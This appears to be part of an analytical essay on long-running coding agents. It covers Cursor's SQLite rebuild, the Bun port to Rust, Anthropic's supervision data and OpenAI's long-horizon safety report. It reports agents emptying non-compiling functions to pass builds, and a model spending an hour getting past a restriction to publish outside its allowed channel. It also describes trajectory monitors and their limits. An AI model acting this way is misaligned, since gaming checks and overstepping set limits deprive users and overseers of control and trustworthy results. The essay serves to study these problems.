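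The main product of these experiments was a web browser. Fortune (2026) described such projects as buggy, incomplete and expensive. In *Analysis of Cursor's Claims About Long-Running Autonomous Coding Agents*, the critic embedding-shape objected that Cursor had implied success without enough evidence. Cursor nevertheless opened its long-running agents to some paying customers in February (*Expanding our long-running agents research preview*, 2026).

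*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July) gives a stronger comparison. Cursor had its old and new groups of agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The groups had the same models and time, and no access to the original code or the tests. After four hours, the new groups passed between 73% and 85% of the tests. The old ones passed between 11% and 77%, and Cursor had to stop one of them early.

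That run, which used the model Grok 4.5, shows how planning can fail when several agents do it at once. The old group saved changes about 70 times as fast as the new one, but ran into more than 70,000 conflicts between those changes. Planners unaware of one another had built three separate packages for the same database language. In the new system, planners make the design decisions themselves, make sure no question is decided in two branches, and record their decisions in shared documents.

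The new system also lets workers change a plan that others depend on. An agent may alter central code if it leaves a comment explaining why. Any code that relied on the old design then fails to build. In this form of lazy monitoring, the failed build triggers the agent responsible for that code to find the comment and adjust its own work.

A run cost less when an expensive model planned for cheaper workers. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the run cost $10,565, while one with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339. The workers accounted for $9,373 of the first total and $411 of the second. Lin's explanation is that a detailed plan leaves the workers little to decide. But both models changed between the two runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the plan. Composer is also Cursor's own model. When Claude Fable 5 planned instead of Opus, the planning cost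 slightly less, but the workers used several times as many tokens and the run cost substantially more.

In the SQLite test, the new system worked better than the old one. The test doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because Cursor had also changed how agents save their work, resolve conflicts and review code. Lin also ran two models alone but graded those runs only informally, so there is no proper comparison with a single agent.

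### Porting Bun to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the most detailed account of one long job. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, and many of its bugs came from mistakes in managing memory. Rust, another language, prevents many such mistakes automatically. In May 2026, Sumner supervised Claude agents as they translated the whole program into Rust. The translation took 11 days and used about 50 workflows, which are programmed loops that hand tasks to agents. About 64 agents were running at the busiest times.

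Sumner made the main decisions before the agents wrote any code. They would translate everything at once and keep the existing structure, leaving improvements for later. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Other agents produced a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Reviewer agents checked both documents, and Sumner read over them. He also decided that one agent would write, at least two would look for faults and another would apply corrections. The agents tried the process on three files before the full run on 1,448.

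The goal was unusually well defined. The old program showed what the new one should do, and Bun's tests could check either version because they were written in a third language, TypeScript. The tests made over a million individual checks.

The plan for reaching that goal changed repeatedly. Sumner read the output, looked for problems and had Claude edit the workflows, preferring this to fixing the code by hand.

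| What went wrong | What changed |
|---|---|
| Two minutes into the full run, agents were disrupting one another's unsaved work | New rules on which commands agents could use, then four separate copies of the code |
| Parts of the program depended on one another in circles | Extra workflows to decide where the code belonged and move it |
| Agents replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones | A rule that reviewers reject any workaround that needs a paragraph of justification |
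| Demanding tests overloaded the machine | Limits on the memory and processing power of each test |

Replanning therefore depended on a person noticing a problem. The agents that emptied functions were following their instruction to make the code compile, which did not rule out that shortcut.

All the tests passed before Sumner merged the new code, and he reports that the agents skipped or deleted none. The work used about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's public prices. Users later found 19 regressions, or things that had worked before the change and then broke, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, a natural risk of translating so literally. One came from a temporary number that an agent had put in with a note that a later phase would replace it. None did, and large projects ran into the resulting limit.

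Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet public. Willison found independent signs that Claude Code now contains the Rust version, so the port is in real use. The claim that three engineers would have needed a year is Sumner's own guess. Nobody repeated the port with less preparation or without a supervisor, so we can't tell how much the advance planning contributed. Few projects start with a working original and such thorough tests, so a new product would probably need more replanning.

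### How long agents run and when people step in

Coding agents usually work for much shorter stretches. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then fell somewhat. Turns are shorter than jobs, because an agent that stops to ask about its plan and then works for an hour has taken two turns.

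Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. But experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who continue for 750 sessions may have differed from the others at the start.

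The table shows the most common reasons for stopping.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other details for diagnosing a problem | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had got stuck or was overdoing it | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They could carry on alone with the help they already had | 7% |
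| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step, such as testing, themselves | 7% |
| To get permission before acting | 11% | They changed what they wanted partway through | 5% |

People corrected the agent or gave it information more than six times as often as they changed what they wanted. Most redirection therefore seems to correct the agent's understanding of the task while the goal stays the same. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic notes that features such as Plan Mode may contribute to this difference, and that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

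Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual tool calls by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex goals (67%) than for simple ones (87%). Claude made these classifications and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower.

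The data come from one company's products and mostly describe software work. They show how people supervise agents, but not whether supervision improves the results. Anthropic did not compare similar tasks with and without plan approval, which would be needed to test that. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while success on the hardest tasks doubled, but newer models also came out during those months.

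### Persistence beyond instructions

Someone who steps in only when something looks wrong has to notice it in time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that made this difficult. When a restriction blocked earlier models, they usually stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes acted outside the limits set for it.

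In one test, a model had instructions to post results only to Slack, a messaging service. It was working on a public benchmark whose instructions for participants were to submit results to a public website. The model followed those instructions instead and spent an hour getting past a restriction so that it could publish there.

A flexible plan is meant to let an agent try another route after a failure. OpenAI's model changed its methods but held firmly to its objective, and it treated a deliberate limit as another obstacle. Approving a plan at the start gives little protection against this, because the agent adds the unwanted steps later. Approving steps one at a time can also fail. OpenAI found sequences of actions that each looked acceptable but together produced a result the user wouldn't have approved.

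OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Liu and colleagues had improved their agents' results by repeating the plan. OpenAI instead trained the model to remember better, and reports that it then followed its instructions for longer. The company had paused access to the model after the incidents. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user has reviewed it.

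When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The replays were inexact because the model didn't always try the same thing again. OpenAI reported no serious breach in the several weeks after access resumed. It chose which incidents to describe and didn't publish how many runs there were, how often the model overstepped or how often the monitor paused harmless work. It also introduced the training and the monitoring together, so it's unclear how much the model's own behaviour improved and how much the monitor caught.
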